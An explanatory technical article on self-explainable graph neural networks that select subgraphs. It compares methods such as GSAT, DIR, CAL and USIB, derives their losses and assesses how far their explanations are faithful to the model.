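# Explaining graph neural network embeddings by learned subgraph selection, and how far the explanations can be trusted

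## What is claimed when a selected subgraph is offered as an explanation?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) gives molecules (atoms and bonds), social platforms (users and interactions) and power systems (buses and transmission lines) as examples of data that fit this format. It also notes that GNNs now forecast global weather and predict whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth.

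The network condenses the graph into a vector of numbers, the embedding, and computes its prediction from that vector. Users cannot tell from the embedding why the network made that prediction, so some developers have added a trained module, the selector, that scores the edges of the input graph and keeps a small subgraph. They show users this subgraph as the explanation of the prediction. Researchers have used the word "explanation" to claim several different things, and whether the subgraph qualifies depends on which claim is meant.

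### From a molecule to an embedding

An ethanol molecule can be represented as a graph, with its atoms as nodes and its bonds as edges. If we leave out the five hydrogen atoms bonded to the carbons to keep the example small, the graph is a chain of four atoms, C–C–O–H, with three edges. Each node starts with a vector that identifies its element, which is (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for oxygen and (0, 0, 1) for hydrogen.

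The network then runs several rounds of message passing. In each round, as described in *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), the network computes a message along each edge, gathers the messages that arrive at each node, and combines them with the node's own vector to give a new one. In a real network these steps contain trained weights, but the simplest rule just adds the neighbours' vectors to the node's own. Under that rule the oxygen becomes (1, 1, 1) after one round, because its neighbours are one carbon and the hydrogen. The carbon at the far end becomes (2, 0, 0), with nothing from the oxygen, which is two bonds away. After the second round that carbon is (4, 1, 0), where the 1 comes from the oxygen. In general, a node's vector after k rounds contains information from nodes up to k edges away.

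A prediction about the whole molecule needs a single vector, so pooling merges the four vectors, often by averaging them. For ethanol after two rounds, the average is (3.25, 2, 1.25). The merged vector is the embedding of the graph, and the part of the network that produces it is the encoder. A small network on top, the prediction head, turns the embedding into a label such as "soluble". One can still work backwards from the numbers to the atoms in this toy version, but not in a trained network, because each round also applies nonlinear functions that entangle the features of the graph. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) gives this entanglement as the reason it is hard to tell which patterns a GNN relies on.

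### Adding a selector

A selector gives every edge a score between 0 and 1. For example, it might give the C–C and C–O bonds of ethanol 0.1 each and the O–H bond 0.9. A soft mask multiplies each message by the score of its edge, so the oxygen after one round is (0.1, 1, 0.9), with the carbon's contribution reduced but not removed. A hard mask keeps or drops each edge. If only the O–H bond survives and the encoder runs on those two atoms alone, the embedding after two rounds is (0, 2, 2), where the first entry is zero because no carbon contributed. A drawing of ethanol with the O–H bond highlighted looks the same in both cases.

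Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, write a model of this kind as

f(G) = g(e(G)).

A self-explainable GNN f consists of a selector e and an encoder g with its prediction head, which developers train together. The selector takes the input graph G and selects a subgraph e(G). It is usually a GNN too, and it runs on the complete graph before it scores any part of it.

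A post-hoc explainer such as GNNExplainer (Ying and colleagues) starts from an already trained GNN and leaves it fixed. For a given prediction, GNNExplainer learns a soft mask under which the network still gives that prediction from a small part of the graph, then removes the edges with low mask values. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) calls it a pioneer method and describes a series of successors. One of them, SubgraphX, searches through candidate subgraphs and rates each by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a joint result.

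This difference affects what the subgraph can prove. A post-hoc explainer selects the subgraph in a separate calculation, after the network has made its prediction from the whole graph. Miao and colleagues object that the fixed network learned from whole graphs, so its output on a subgraph may be a poor guide to the information the subgraph contains about the label. A self-explainable GNN selects the subgraph as a stage in making the prediction, which is why its advocates make bolder claims.

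### From beer reviews to molecules

The design comes from research on text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one module to pick words out of a review and another to predict the rating from those words alone. They called the picked words a rationale, which had to be short and suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. The training data did not mark which words to pick. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, credits the group with introducing the task.

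Their main test used about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. For a five-star appearance rating, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Annotators had marked what each sentence was about in roughly 1,000 reviews. On these, the method selected 14% of the text for appearance, and 96.3% of the selected words fell in sentences about appearance. An attention model, which weights words without cutting any out, reached 80.6%.

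GNNExplainer brought subgraph explanations to graphs in 2019, in post-hoc form. Self-explainable versions followed. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the selected subgraph a "rationale", a term taken from research on text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) treats subgraph extraction as one of two main approaches to interpretable GNNs. The other is to search for patterns that recur across many graphs.

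A subgraph that explains a prediction is useful to scientists. Miao and colleagues point out that in physics and biochemistry, the pattern behind an accurate prediction is often more useful than the prediction itself. A chemist who learns which functional group gives a molecule some property knows what to try next. Their example is the hydroxy group (–OH), which often makes a molecule soluble in water. Ying and colleagues showed that GNNExplainer picks out NO2 groups and rings in molecules.

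Auditors, by contrast, need to know whether a model uses information it should not, such as a person's gender, and a highlighted subgraph without that information seems to show that the model does not use it. Azzolin and colleagues list power grid analysis, health forecasting and drug discovery among the high-stakes uses for which self-explainable GNNs seem suitable.

### Plausible, faithful, causal

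Someone who presents a selected subgraph as an explanation may be making any of three claims. The first, plausibility, is that the subgraph matches what an expert would have pointed to. The second, faithfulness, is that the model's output depends on the subgraph. The third is that the subgraph produces the label in the world, for instance that it makes ethanol dissolve. In that example the third claim is about chemistry, so its truth does not depend on the model.

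An example from Wu and colleagues shows how these claims can differ. They describe artificial graphs in which a small motif, such as a house shape, is attached to a larger base, such as a tree. The motif alone determines the label, but 90% of the house motifs in the training data sit on tree bases, so a GNN can reach high accuracy by recognising trees. If a model does this and the selector highlights the tree, the explanation is faithful, although it would puzzle an expert and is wrong about the cause of the label. If the selector highlights the house while the prediction still depends on the tree, the explanation would seem right to an expert and correctly identifies the cause of the label, but it is unfaithful to the model. It also hides why the model will fail when houses appear on other bases.

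Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. By this standard, the 96.3% for beer reviews measures only plausibility, because it records agreement with annotators.

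Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explainable GNNs to select subgraphs very close to the ones people regard as correct, then showed that the models also relied on attributes outside those subgraphs. A good match with human expectations therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Because they manipulated the training to get this result, it does not show how often ordinary models behave this way.

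Many papers still shift from one claim to another. Ying and colleagues define an explanation by its role in the GNN's prediction, which concerns faithfulness, but they measured their headline improvement of up to 43.0% in "explanation accuracy" by comparing explanations with motifs they had planted in the graphs. If the GNN had learned some other cue, a perfectly faithful explanation would have scored badly.

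### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers test faithfulness more directly by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. The selected subgraph is sufficient if the output stays the same when they change or remove the rest of the graph, called the complement. It is necessary if changing or removing the subgraph itself changes the output. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if it has both properties.

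A selected subgraph is often either sufficient or necessary for the model's answer, but not both. Suppose a model answers "soluble" whenever a molecule contains an -OH group. In ethanol, the group is both sufficient and necessary for that answer. Ethylene glycol has two such groups, and each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the model would give the same answer if only the other were present. Azzolin and colleagues prove the general point with a classifier that labels a graph positive if it has any edge at all. A single edge is then a fully sufficient explanation, but in a graph with several edges its necessity is zero. Only an explanation that contains every edge scores above zero on necessity, which makes it useless to a reader who wanted a short one.

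Sufficiency has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the subgraph alone gives the same output as the full graph. On the strong reading, the output also stays the same when any part of the rest of the graph is put back. Another classifier from the same paper shows the difference. It labels a graph positive if every node has at least one edge, so a graph with two connected nodes and a third isolated node is negative. A user would expect the isolated node to be the explanation, but the weak reading accepts all three nodes equally, because each one is isolated when presented alone and so gets a negative label. Of the three, the strong reading accepts only the isolated node, because either of the others gets a positive label once its neighbour alone is put back.

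### The strong claim

The argument for self-explainable GNNs is that the selected subgraph explains the prediction because the encoder and its head receive only that subgraph, so their output can depend on nothing else. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, assumes this when it says that the extracted subgraphs "serve as intrinsic explanations for the model decision".

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) made the argument most plainly, for text, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their system, FRESH, trains its parts separately. One network scores the words of a document, an extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, and a classifier learns only from those words. The scores can come from any method, even one that misrepresents the network that produced them. Jain and colleagues still call the kept text a faithful explanation, because it "was the only text available to the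 predictor".

They had good reason to insist on a hard cut at the input. In current language models, the vector for one word can contain information from every other word in the text, so a heat map over those vectors does not show what each word contributed. Graphs have the same problem. In ethanol, the end carbon's vector contains information about the oxygen by the second round of message passing.

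With a hard mask, the argument is sound for g, because the encoder cannot use an edge it never received. Jain and colleagues claim only that their rationales are faithful with respect to the classifier. But the user asked about f, which includes the selector. The selector processed all of ethanol before it scored the O–H bond highest, and the formula does not limit what it computed. It could even work out the label and signal it to the head through its choice of subgraph. Sufficiency is also affected, because f may depend on the complement even though g ignores it. When a tester alters the complement and reruns the whole model, the selector scores the altered graph afresh and may pick a different subgraph.

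*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) supports this objection by comparing a rationale to the embedding in an ordinary classifier. The classifier's last layer computes its output from the embedding alone, yet nobody concludes that the embedding explains the prediction, because nobody understands how the earlier layers produced it. The paper argues that a rationale fails to explain the prediction for the same reason, even though people can read it.

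Zheng and colleagues also tested how well people understand selectors. They replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms and looked only at cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The selected words changed in 22.6% of cases for a model with hard selection and in 33.5% for one with continuous scores. Graduate students with machine learning knowledge then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, which the researchers considered about the level of guessing. The study was small and concerned text, but there is no obvious reason to expect a selector on graphs to be easier to follow.

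How much this matters depends on what people do with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a user who disputes a decision by arguing that the model wrongly ignored some passage. The complaint assumes that a passage outside the selection played no part in the decision. A developer who sorts errors into "looked in the wrong place" and "looked in the right place and drew the wrong conclusion" assumes that the selector only gathers evidence and the predictor draws the conclusion. The form f(G) = g(e(G)) does not guarantee this division, so experiments are needed to check whether a given model has it. Their other 2020 paper recommends that researchers treat "inherently interpretable" as an unproven claim and test such models for faithfulness in the same way as post-hoc methods.

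## How does a selector score edges, and how is it trained?

The training data do not mark which edges matter, so a selector learns its scores from how well the prediction head does on the masked graph. That signal alone does little to keep scores low. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured edge scores in attention models trained only to classify correctly. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the average score was 89%. Most methods therefore add a constraint on what reaches the encoder, and that constraint determines what a low or middling score means.

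Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), the method of Miao and colleagues, uses random noise as its constraint.

### Two passes through one network

GSAT runs the same GNN twice on each graph. The first pass covers the complete graph and produces a vector h for every node. For each edge, a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) takes the vectors of the two end nodes, u and v, and outputs one number. A sigmoid function σ then maps that number to a score between 0 and 1:

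p_uv = σ(MLP([h_u ; h_v])).

In the toy version of ethanol, the vectors after two rounds are (3, 3, 2) for the oxygen and (1, 2, 2) for the hydrogen, and the selector computes the O–H bond's score from those six numbers. The first number in the oxygen's vector includes contributions from both carbons, so the bond's score also depends on atoms elsewhere in the molecule.

During training, GSAT treats each edge's score as a probability p and keeps the edge with that probability, independently of the others (a Bernoulli draw). Suppose the C–C and C–O bonds of ethanol score 0.7 and the O–H bond scores 0.95. GSAT then keeps the whole molecule in 47% of draws and only the O–H bond in 9%. The second pass runs the GNN on the kept edges, and pooling and the prediction head follow as usual.

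Coin flips cause a technical problem. Training works by calculating how the loss would change if a score changed slightly, but an edge that is either present or absent does not change gradually. GSAT gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which Jang, Gu and Poole published in 2017. For a choice between two outcomes, the trick draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and computes an edge weight

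α = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + w) / τ),

where w is the MLP's output before the sigmoid and τ is a setting called the temperature. The weight α exceeds one half with probability exactly p, and it varies smoothly with w, so gradients can flow back to the selector. At a low temperature, almost every α is close to 0 or 1. Miao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout and did not tune it. At that temperature, an edge with p = 0.7 gets a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 in about three draws out of four. The encoder therefore trains mostly on weakened edges, and seldom on graphs from which edges are truly missing.

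Randomness plays no part after training. Tai and colleagues explain that most models of this kind use the scores themselves as a soft mask when they predict. Jain and colleagues' argument for a hard cut therefore does not apply to GSAT, because its encoder receives every edge with a score above zero.

To present an explanation, the user ranks the edges by p and keeps the top ones, up to the budget. For their pictures, Miao and colleagues also rescaled each graph's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. With this rescaling, a graph with scores from 0.68 to 0.75 would look as sharply divided as one with scores from 0.05 to 0.99.

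For molecules, scoring the atoms was more useful than scoring the bonds directly. The weight of a bond is then the product of the weights of its two atoms, so a bond between two atoms that each score 0.7 is kept in only 49% of draws.

### Deriving the loss

GSAT's loss comes from the information bottleneck, a training goal that keeps information about the target and limits information about the input. If G is the input graph, Y its label and G_S the sampled subgraph, the goal is to

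maximise I(G_S; Y) subject to I(G_S; G) ≤ γ,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and γ is the limit. Miao and colleagues chose to limit information because a limit on the number of edges would suit some molecules and not others. The groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a ten-carbon ring system, and one molecule may contain several relevant groups far apart.

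Moving the limit into the objective means minimising −I(G_S; Y) + β I(G_S; G), where β sets how heavily to penalise the information G_S carries about G. Calculating this exactly would require the probabilities of all possible subgraphs, so GSAT replaces each mutual information term with a bound it can compute.

For the information about the label, the bound is

I(G_S; Y) ≥ E[log P(Y | G_S)] + H(Y),

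where E is an average over the data and P is the probability that the prediction head gives to the correct label. H(Y), the entropy of the labels, is a constant that training cannot change. Raising this bound therefore amounts to lowering the ordinary classification loss, known as cross-entropy.

For the information about the input, GSAT compares the selector's coin flips with a reference distribution that ignores the graph and draws every possible edge with the same probability r. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its average over graphs can never be smaller than I(G_S; G). Because the coin flips are independent, it splits into a sum over edges, and the loss becomes

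−log P(Y | G_S) + β Σ [ p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ],

plus a constant. Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of edges, which turns the sum into an average. Their default for r is 0.7, with 0.5 on two datasets. Training starts with r at 0.9 and lowers it by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches the chosen value.

The table gives the KL term for one edge at r = 0.7, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The last column gives a simple size penalty, which equals the edge's score. The two columns use different units, so only their patterns can be compared.

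| Edge score p | KL term at r = 0.7 | Size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1 |

If an edge makes no difference to the prediction, only the KL term affects its score, which drifts towards 0.7. Under a size penalty it would drift to 0. A GSAT score of 0.7 therefore means "no evidence either way", not moderate importance. The KL term penalizes a score of 0.1 more than twice as heavily as a score of 1, so the selector will rarely give an edge a score near zero unless the edge harms the prediction.

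Measurements by Tai and colleagues partly fit this account. The average GSAT edge score was 74% on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain either a house shape or a five-node ring. It was 57% on Benzene and 44% on Mutagenicity, both sets of molecules. None of these averages is close to zero, but 44% is below the range that Miao and colleagues recommend for r, 0.5 to 0.9. The selector must therefore have scored many edges in Mutagenicity well below the neutral value.

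An edge can also carry information when its KL term is zero. The coin flips only remove edges, so every edge in the sample is a real edge of the input. If a tree-shaped base has 20 edges that all score 0.7, about 14 of them reach the encoder in each draw, and these may still be recognisable as part of a tree. The loss counts this information only in its constant, which includes about 1.2 nats for each pair of nodes without an edge. Because training cannot change the constant, it has no effect on the scores.

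### Removing the noise

Miao and colleagues tested the effect of the noise by removing it, which made each edge's weight equal to p. They used Spurious-Motif, the motif-and-base graphs of Wu and colleagues. The bias b is the share of training graphs in which the motif has its usual base. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. Guessing gives 50%.

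| Version of GSAT | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and KL term | 79.8 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| Noise only | 66.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| KL term only | 59.6 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Neither | 63.4 | 60.6 | 66.2 |

The KL term without noise did worse than no constraint at all, probably because a fixed weight of 0.7 doesn't block any information. The message arrives at 70% of its strength, and later layers can scale it up again. The KL term then only pulls all the scores towards the same value. With noise, an edge's message reaches the encoder reliably only if its score is high, so the selector has to raise the scores of the edges that are necessary for the prediction.

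The size of the effect depends on the network. These results come from GIN, a standard GNN, and the versions without the KL term varied widely between training runs. With PNA, a more expressive network, removing the noise lowered the AUC by 4 to 11 points. Prediction accuracy, however, was higher with noise only than with full GSAT for GIN at b = 0.9 (50% against 44%), although the spread between runs was about as large as the difference.

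### Limits on size

SMGNN, which Azzolin and colleagues developed in 2025, uses the size penalty. In the notation of Tai and colleagues, its loss is

cross-entropy + β |G_S| / |G|,

where |G_S| is the sum of all edge scores and |G| is the number of edges. Every edge pays the same price per unit of score, so an edge that does not help the prediction drifts towards 0. The averages that Tai and colleagues measured were lower than GSAT's, at 47% on Benzene and 20% on Mutagenicity. An older method, GISST, adds a term based on the entropy of each score. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so penalising it moves scores towards 0 or 1.

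Miao and colleagues reported that their KL term recovered planted motifs better than a size penalty, even after they had searched for the best penalty strength. They present GSAT's lack of any assumption about size as an advantage. Azzolin and colleagues qualify this with a theorem about ideal conditions, in which the model always predicts correctly and its scores take only two values, 0 and 1 under the size penalty or r and 1 under GSAT's loss. Each selected edge then adds log(1/r) to the KL term, or 0.36 nats at r = 0.7, so the term acts as a size penalty. Both losses reach their minimum exactly when the selected subgraph is the smallest one that yields the right label. The theorem treats edges at r as unselected, although in GSAT these still reach the encoder.

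Discovering Invariant Rationales (DIR), the method of Wu and colleagues, fixes the size in advance. It scores an edge by the dot product of its two node vectors, M_uv = σ(z_u · z_v), and keeps the K highest-scoring edges, where

K = ratio × number of edges.

If the selector keeps 40% of edges, an example ratio from Wu and colleagues, it picks 4 bonds from a molecule with 10 and 20 from a molecule with 50, even if the same small group explains both labels. Whether it picks an edge also depends on how the other edges in the graph score. The selector must fill the 40% quota in every graph, so selection alone is weak evidence that an edge matters.

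### An information limit without noise

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, used the same bottleneck objective two years before GSAT. They considered a reference distribution like GSAT's but rejected the idea, because they saw no reasonable choice of distribution for subgraphs. Their method, IB-subgraph, estimates I(G; G_S) with an additional network T that takes a graph and a subgraph and outputs a number. It relies on the Donsker–Varadhan formula,

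I(G; G_S) = max over T of { E_true[T] − log E_mixed[exp(T)] }.

E_true averages over graphs paired with their own subgraphs, and E_mixed averages over graphs paired with subgraphs from other graphs. The more information a subgraph contains about its graph, the more easily T can distinguish the true pairs from the mixed ones. Training therefore has an inner loop, which improves T for a number of steps, and an outer loop, which uses the resulting estimate to update the selector and the prediction head.

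IB-subgraph assigns each node a probability of belonging to the subgraph and uses no coin flips. Early in training these probabilities can all be close to one half, which makes the training unstable. To counter this, Yu and colleagues added a connectivity loss,

‖Norm(SᵀAS) − I₂‖,

where S holds the node assignments, A records which nodes share an edge, Norm makes each row sum to 1, and I₂ is the two-by-two identity matrix. The loss is low when few edges run between the subgraph and its complement. In ethanol, selecting the oxygen and its hydrogen cuts one bond and gives a loss of 0.67. Selecting the oxygen and the far carbon cuts all three bonds and gives a loss of 2. This favours a compact functional group, but it counts against a correct answer that consists of separate pieces. Miao and colleagues built such a case, in which the label depends on whether a graph contains two house motifs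 or three.

They also point out that when selection has no noise, limiting the mutual information means limiting the entropy of the subgraph itself. Mutual information is the subgraph's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the input graph is known, and none remains if the input graph fixes the subgraph. Limiting the subgraph's entropy tends to favour small subgraphs, because there are fewer of them. GSAT can instead lower the mutual information by making the selection more random.

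The inner loop is also slow. In tests by Miao and colleagues, 100 epochs of IB-subgraph on a large set of molecules took about 150 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for GSAT.

### Intervening on the complement

A cap on size or information does not stop a selector from choosing a base that merely tends to accompany the motif. DIR tackles this by swapping complements. It stores the complements of the training graphs in a memory bank and pairs each selected subgraph with complements from other graphs. The encoder and two classifiers process the subgraph and the complement separately, and the complement's output rescales the subgraph's prediction. The training goal is to minimise

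mean risk + λ × variance of the risk,

where the risk is the average prediction loss with a given complement in place. If the selector has picked out a house motif, the prediction should survive a change from a tree base to a ladder. If it has picked the tree and left the house in the complement, a swap brings in another graph's motif, and the risk should vary with whatever comes in. At prediction time DIR drops the complement branch and uses only the selected subgraph.

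Causal Attention Learning (CAL), which Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, introduced, uses soft masks on both nodes and edges. Each element gets two scores that sum to 1, one for the "causal" part of the graph and one for the "trivial" part. The loss is

L_sup + λ₁ L_unif + λ₂ L_caus.

L_sup is the classification loss on the causal part. L_unif pushes the prediction from the trivial part towards equal probabilities for all labels. For L_caus, CAL adds the embedding of one graph's causal part to the embedding of another graph's trivial part and trains the model to predict the first graph's label from the sum. Sui and colleagues mix embeddings because rearranging the graphs themselves could break rules such as how many bonds an atom can form.

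None of CAL's three losses limits the size of the causal part. If it included the whole graph, the trivial part would be empty and carry no information about the label, which would satisfy L_unif. Sui and colleagues argue that this will not happen because the causal part has more mutual information with the label than the full graph has. As stated, this is impossible, because a part computed from a graph can't contain more information about the label than the graph itself, although the information may be easier for a network to use once irrelevant parts are removed. Tai and colleagues measured an average CAL edge score of 67% on BA-2Motifs and 61% on Benzene.

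Tai and colleagues also say that CAL makes its final prediction with the classifier trained on the mixed embeddings. There is no mixing at prediction time, so this classifier receives the causal part and the complement of the same graph. The complement therefore contributes directly to the prediction, and a picture of the causal part alone omits some of the classifier's input.

### Selecting after the model is trained

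Among post-hoc explainers, GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each graph, while PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues published in 2020, trains one scoring network for all graphs and samples edges at random so that gradients can guide the search. Both methods minimise a loss of the form

prediction loss on the masked graph + λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ H(m),

where m is the mask value of an edge and H(m) is its entropy. The λ₁ term keeps the mask small, and the λ₂ term moves its values towards 0 or 1.

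Miao and colleagues describe this as a one-step projection. Training first finds the network that predicts best from whole graphs. The explainer then looks for the small subgraph that degrades that network's predictions least. Unlike joint training, this approach cannot adjust the network to the subgraphs, so if the network predicts poorly on small graphs, the explainer may miss the right subgraph.

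In the experiments, GNNExplainer's training loss stayed high on BA-2Motifs and its masks were poor. On Mutag, a set of molecules with known mutagenic groups, PGExplainer found good subgraphs within the first five to ten epochs, while its loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the subgraphs much worse, presumably because the explainer had found features that happened to separate the training examples. A user who didn't already know the correct subgraphs would not know when to stop training.

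The results also depended on which trained network was being explained, even though all the networks predicted well. PGExplainer's AUC on Mutag averaged 61% over ten networks, with a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with the 87% originally reported for one selected network. Two jointly trained methods also varied widely in the same tests, with standard deviations of 28 points for IB-subgraph on BA-2Motifs and 29 points for DIR on Mutag.

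This objection is sound if the aim is to find the part of the graph that determines the label. It is weaker if the aim is to explain a particular network, because two equally accurate networks may use different cues, and a faithful explainer should then explain them differently.

### What the theorem guarantees

Miao and colleagues support GSAT with a proof, their Theorem 4.1. It assumes that every graph contains a subgraph G* that determines the label through

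Y = f(G*) + ε,

where f is invertible, so that f(G*) identifies G*, and ε is noise that is independent of the graph. The theorem states that for any β between 0 and 1, choosing G_S = G* maximises the bottleneck objective I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G).

The proof begins by rewriting the objective. Because G_S comes from G, it adds no information about the label to what G already contains, and the objective becomes

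(1 − β) I(Y; G) − (1 − β) I(G; Y | G_S) − β I(G; G_S | Y).

The selector cannot change I(Y; G). The other two quantities are never negative, so the best possible result is zero for both. I(G; Y | G_S) is the extra information about the label in the rest of the graph once G_S is known. It is zero for G*, because only independent noise remains. I(G; G_S | Y) is the information G_S gives about the graph beyond the label. Miao and colleagues argue that this is also zero for G*, because inverting f recovers G* from Y − ε.

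If the argument holds, it rules out the preference for misleading bases. A tree that accompanies the house motif in 90% of cases leaves some of the label unexplained, so I(G; Y | G_S) stays above zero, whereas it is zero for the house alone because the house fully explains the label.

However, the last step of the proof works only without noise. Recovering G* from Y − ε requires knowing ε, but the formula is conditional on Y alone. Suppose two motifs are equally common and determine the label, but random errors flip 10% of the labels. The motif then provides 0.37 nats of information about the label and 0.69 nats about the graph, so the objective is 0.37 − 0.69β. Selecting nothing gives zero, which is better than the true motif whenever β is above 0.53, although the theorem is supposed to hold for every β up to 1.

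The proof is valid for noise-free labels, but it requires f to be invertible, which is a strict condition because each label must then correspond to exactly one subgraph. BA-2Motifs and Spurious-Motif are designed to meet this condition, though chance can produce exceptions. Solubility does not meet it. Miao and colleagues list both –OH and –NH2 as groups that make a molecule soluble, so which group is present can't be determined from the label "soluble".

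Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the true subgraph is an optimum, not that it is the only one. It also applies to the exact objective, which removes everything outside G*. GSAT is trained on the version with the KL term, under which edges outside G* can stay at 0.7 and keep passing messages to the encoder.

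## How can a subgraph explain an embedding that was trained without labels?

GSAT, SMGNN, DIR and CAL all train with a prediction loss, which requires labels, but many encoders are trained without them. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a common practice in industry in which developers train an encoder on many unlabelled graphs, freeze it, and then train small prediction heads on its embeddings, sometimes for hundreds of tasks. The developers may not know any of these tasks when they train the encoder.

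Contrastive learning is one way to train such an encoder. The developer makes two altered copies of each graph, for instance by deleting nodes at random. The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to copies of the same graph and dissimilar embeddings to copies of different graphs. A graph's embedding, Z, is then a vector that distinguishes it from other graphs, but no entry in the vector stands for a label such as "soluble".

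Deleting an edge nearly always changes an embedding a little, so we can't judge the edge's importance by whether the output changes, as we could with a label. In the toy version of ethanol, the embedding was (3.25, 2, 1.25). Deleting the C–C bond, but keeping all four atoms, moves it to (1.5, 1.75, 1.25), a distance of 1.77. Deleting the O–H bond moves it to (3, 1.25, 0.25), a distance of 1.27. The C–C bond matters more by distance, but a prediction head that used only the third entry would be affected by deleting the O–H bond and not the C–C bond. An explanation of Z therefore depends on which changes to the vector we treat as important.

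### Unsupervised Subgraph Information Bottleneck

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, use mutual information to decide. Their method, Unsupervised Subgraph Information Bottleneck (USIB), is a post-hoc explainer that puts the embedding Z where the information bottleneck has the label. With G as the input graph and S as the selected subgraph, the goal is to

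maximise I(Z; S) − β I(G; S).

The first term alone would not work. Because the selector computes S from G, S can't contain information about Z that G lacks, so

I(Z; S) = I(Z; G) − I(Z; G | S) ≤ I(Z; G).

The whole graph reaches this limit, which makes S = G a perfect but useless answer. The second term is there to exclude it.

To estimate I(Z; S), USIB trains an additional network f that takes a subgraph and an embedding and outputs a number. The estimate, named after Jensen and Shannon, is

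max over f of { E_true[−sp(−f(S, Z))] − E_mixed[sp(f(S, Z))] }, with sp(x) = log(1 + eˣ).

E_true and E_mixed average over true and shuffled pairs, as in IB-subgraph, but each pair now consists of a subgraph and an embedding. The formula is the score of a classifier that tries to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. It equals −1.39 for guessing and approaches 0 for perfect discrimination. Once f can match every subgraph to its embedding, the estimate cannot increase further, even if Z contains information that S lacks.

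The network f processes the subgraph with a GNN of its own, joins the result to Z and passes both through an MLP:

f(S, Z) = MLP([GNN(S) ; Z]).

For I(G; S), Zheng and colleagues start from the bound

I(G; S) = H(S) − H(S | G) ≤ H(S),

where H is entropy. They sample edges with independent coin flips and Gumbel-softmax, as in GSAT. Averaged over the flips, the penalty for a graph is

−Σ [ p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ],

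where p is the edge score. This is the entropy term that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also use.

The selector computes p separately for each graph, so the sum in this formula measures H(S | G), the uncertainty about the selection once the graph is known, rather than the H(S) used in the derivation. A selector that gave every edge a score of 1 would incur no penalty and would return the whole graph, which is the solution the term should exclude. The penalty pushes scores toward 0 or 1 without limiting the size of the subgraph. Zheng and colleagues found that results got worse when β was too low or too high, so the term does affect the selection in practice.

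The last step guarantees a small subgraph. The user chooses what share of the edges to keep, and USIB returns the highest-weighted edges up to that share. As with DIR, the same share applies to every graph.

### When the embedding stands in for the label

People usually care about an embedding Z because of some later task with a label Y, so Zheng and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the embedding to that task. In the theorem, "sufficient" and "necessary" describe the embedding, not the selected subgraph. Z is sufficient for Y if the graph contains no further information about the label once Z is known, that is, if I(G; Y | Z) = 0. Z is necessary for Y if it contains no information about the graph beyond the label, that is, if I(G; Z | Y) = 0.

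The theorem assumes that S is conditionally independent of Y and Z given G, which holds when the selector computes S from the graph alone. It then states:

- if Z is sufficient for Y, then I(S; Z) ≥ I(S; Y);
- if Z is necessary for Y, then I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; Y);
- if Z is both, then I(S; Z) = I(S; Y).

All three follow from one identity,

I(S; Z) − I(S; Y) = I(S; Z | Y) − I(S; Y | Z),

because sufficiency makes the last term zero and necessity makes the one before it zero. In the third case, a subgraph that is informative about the embedding is equally informative about the label, so USIB could find the right subgraph for a task without ever using its labels.

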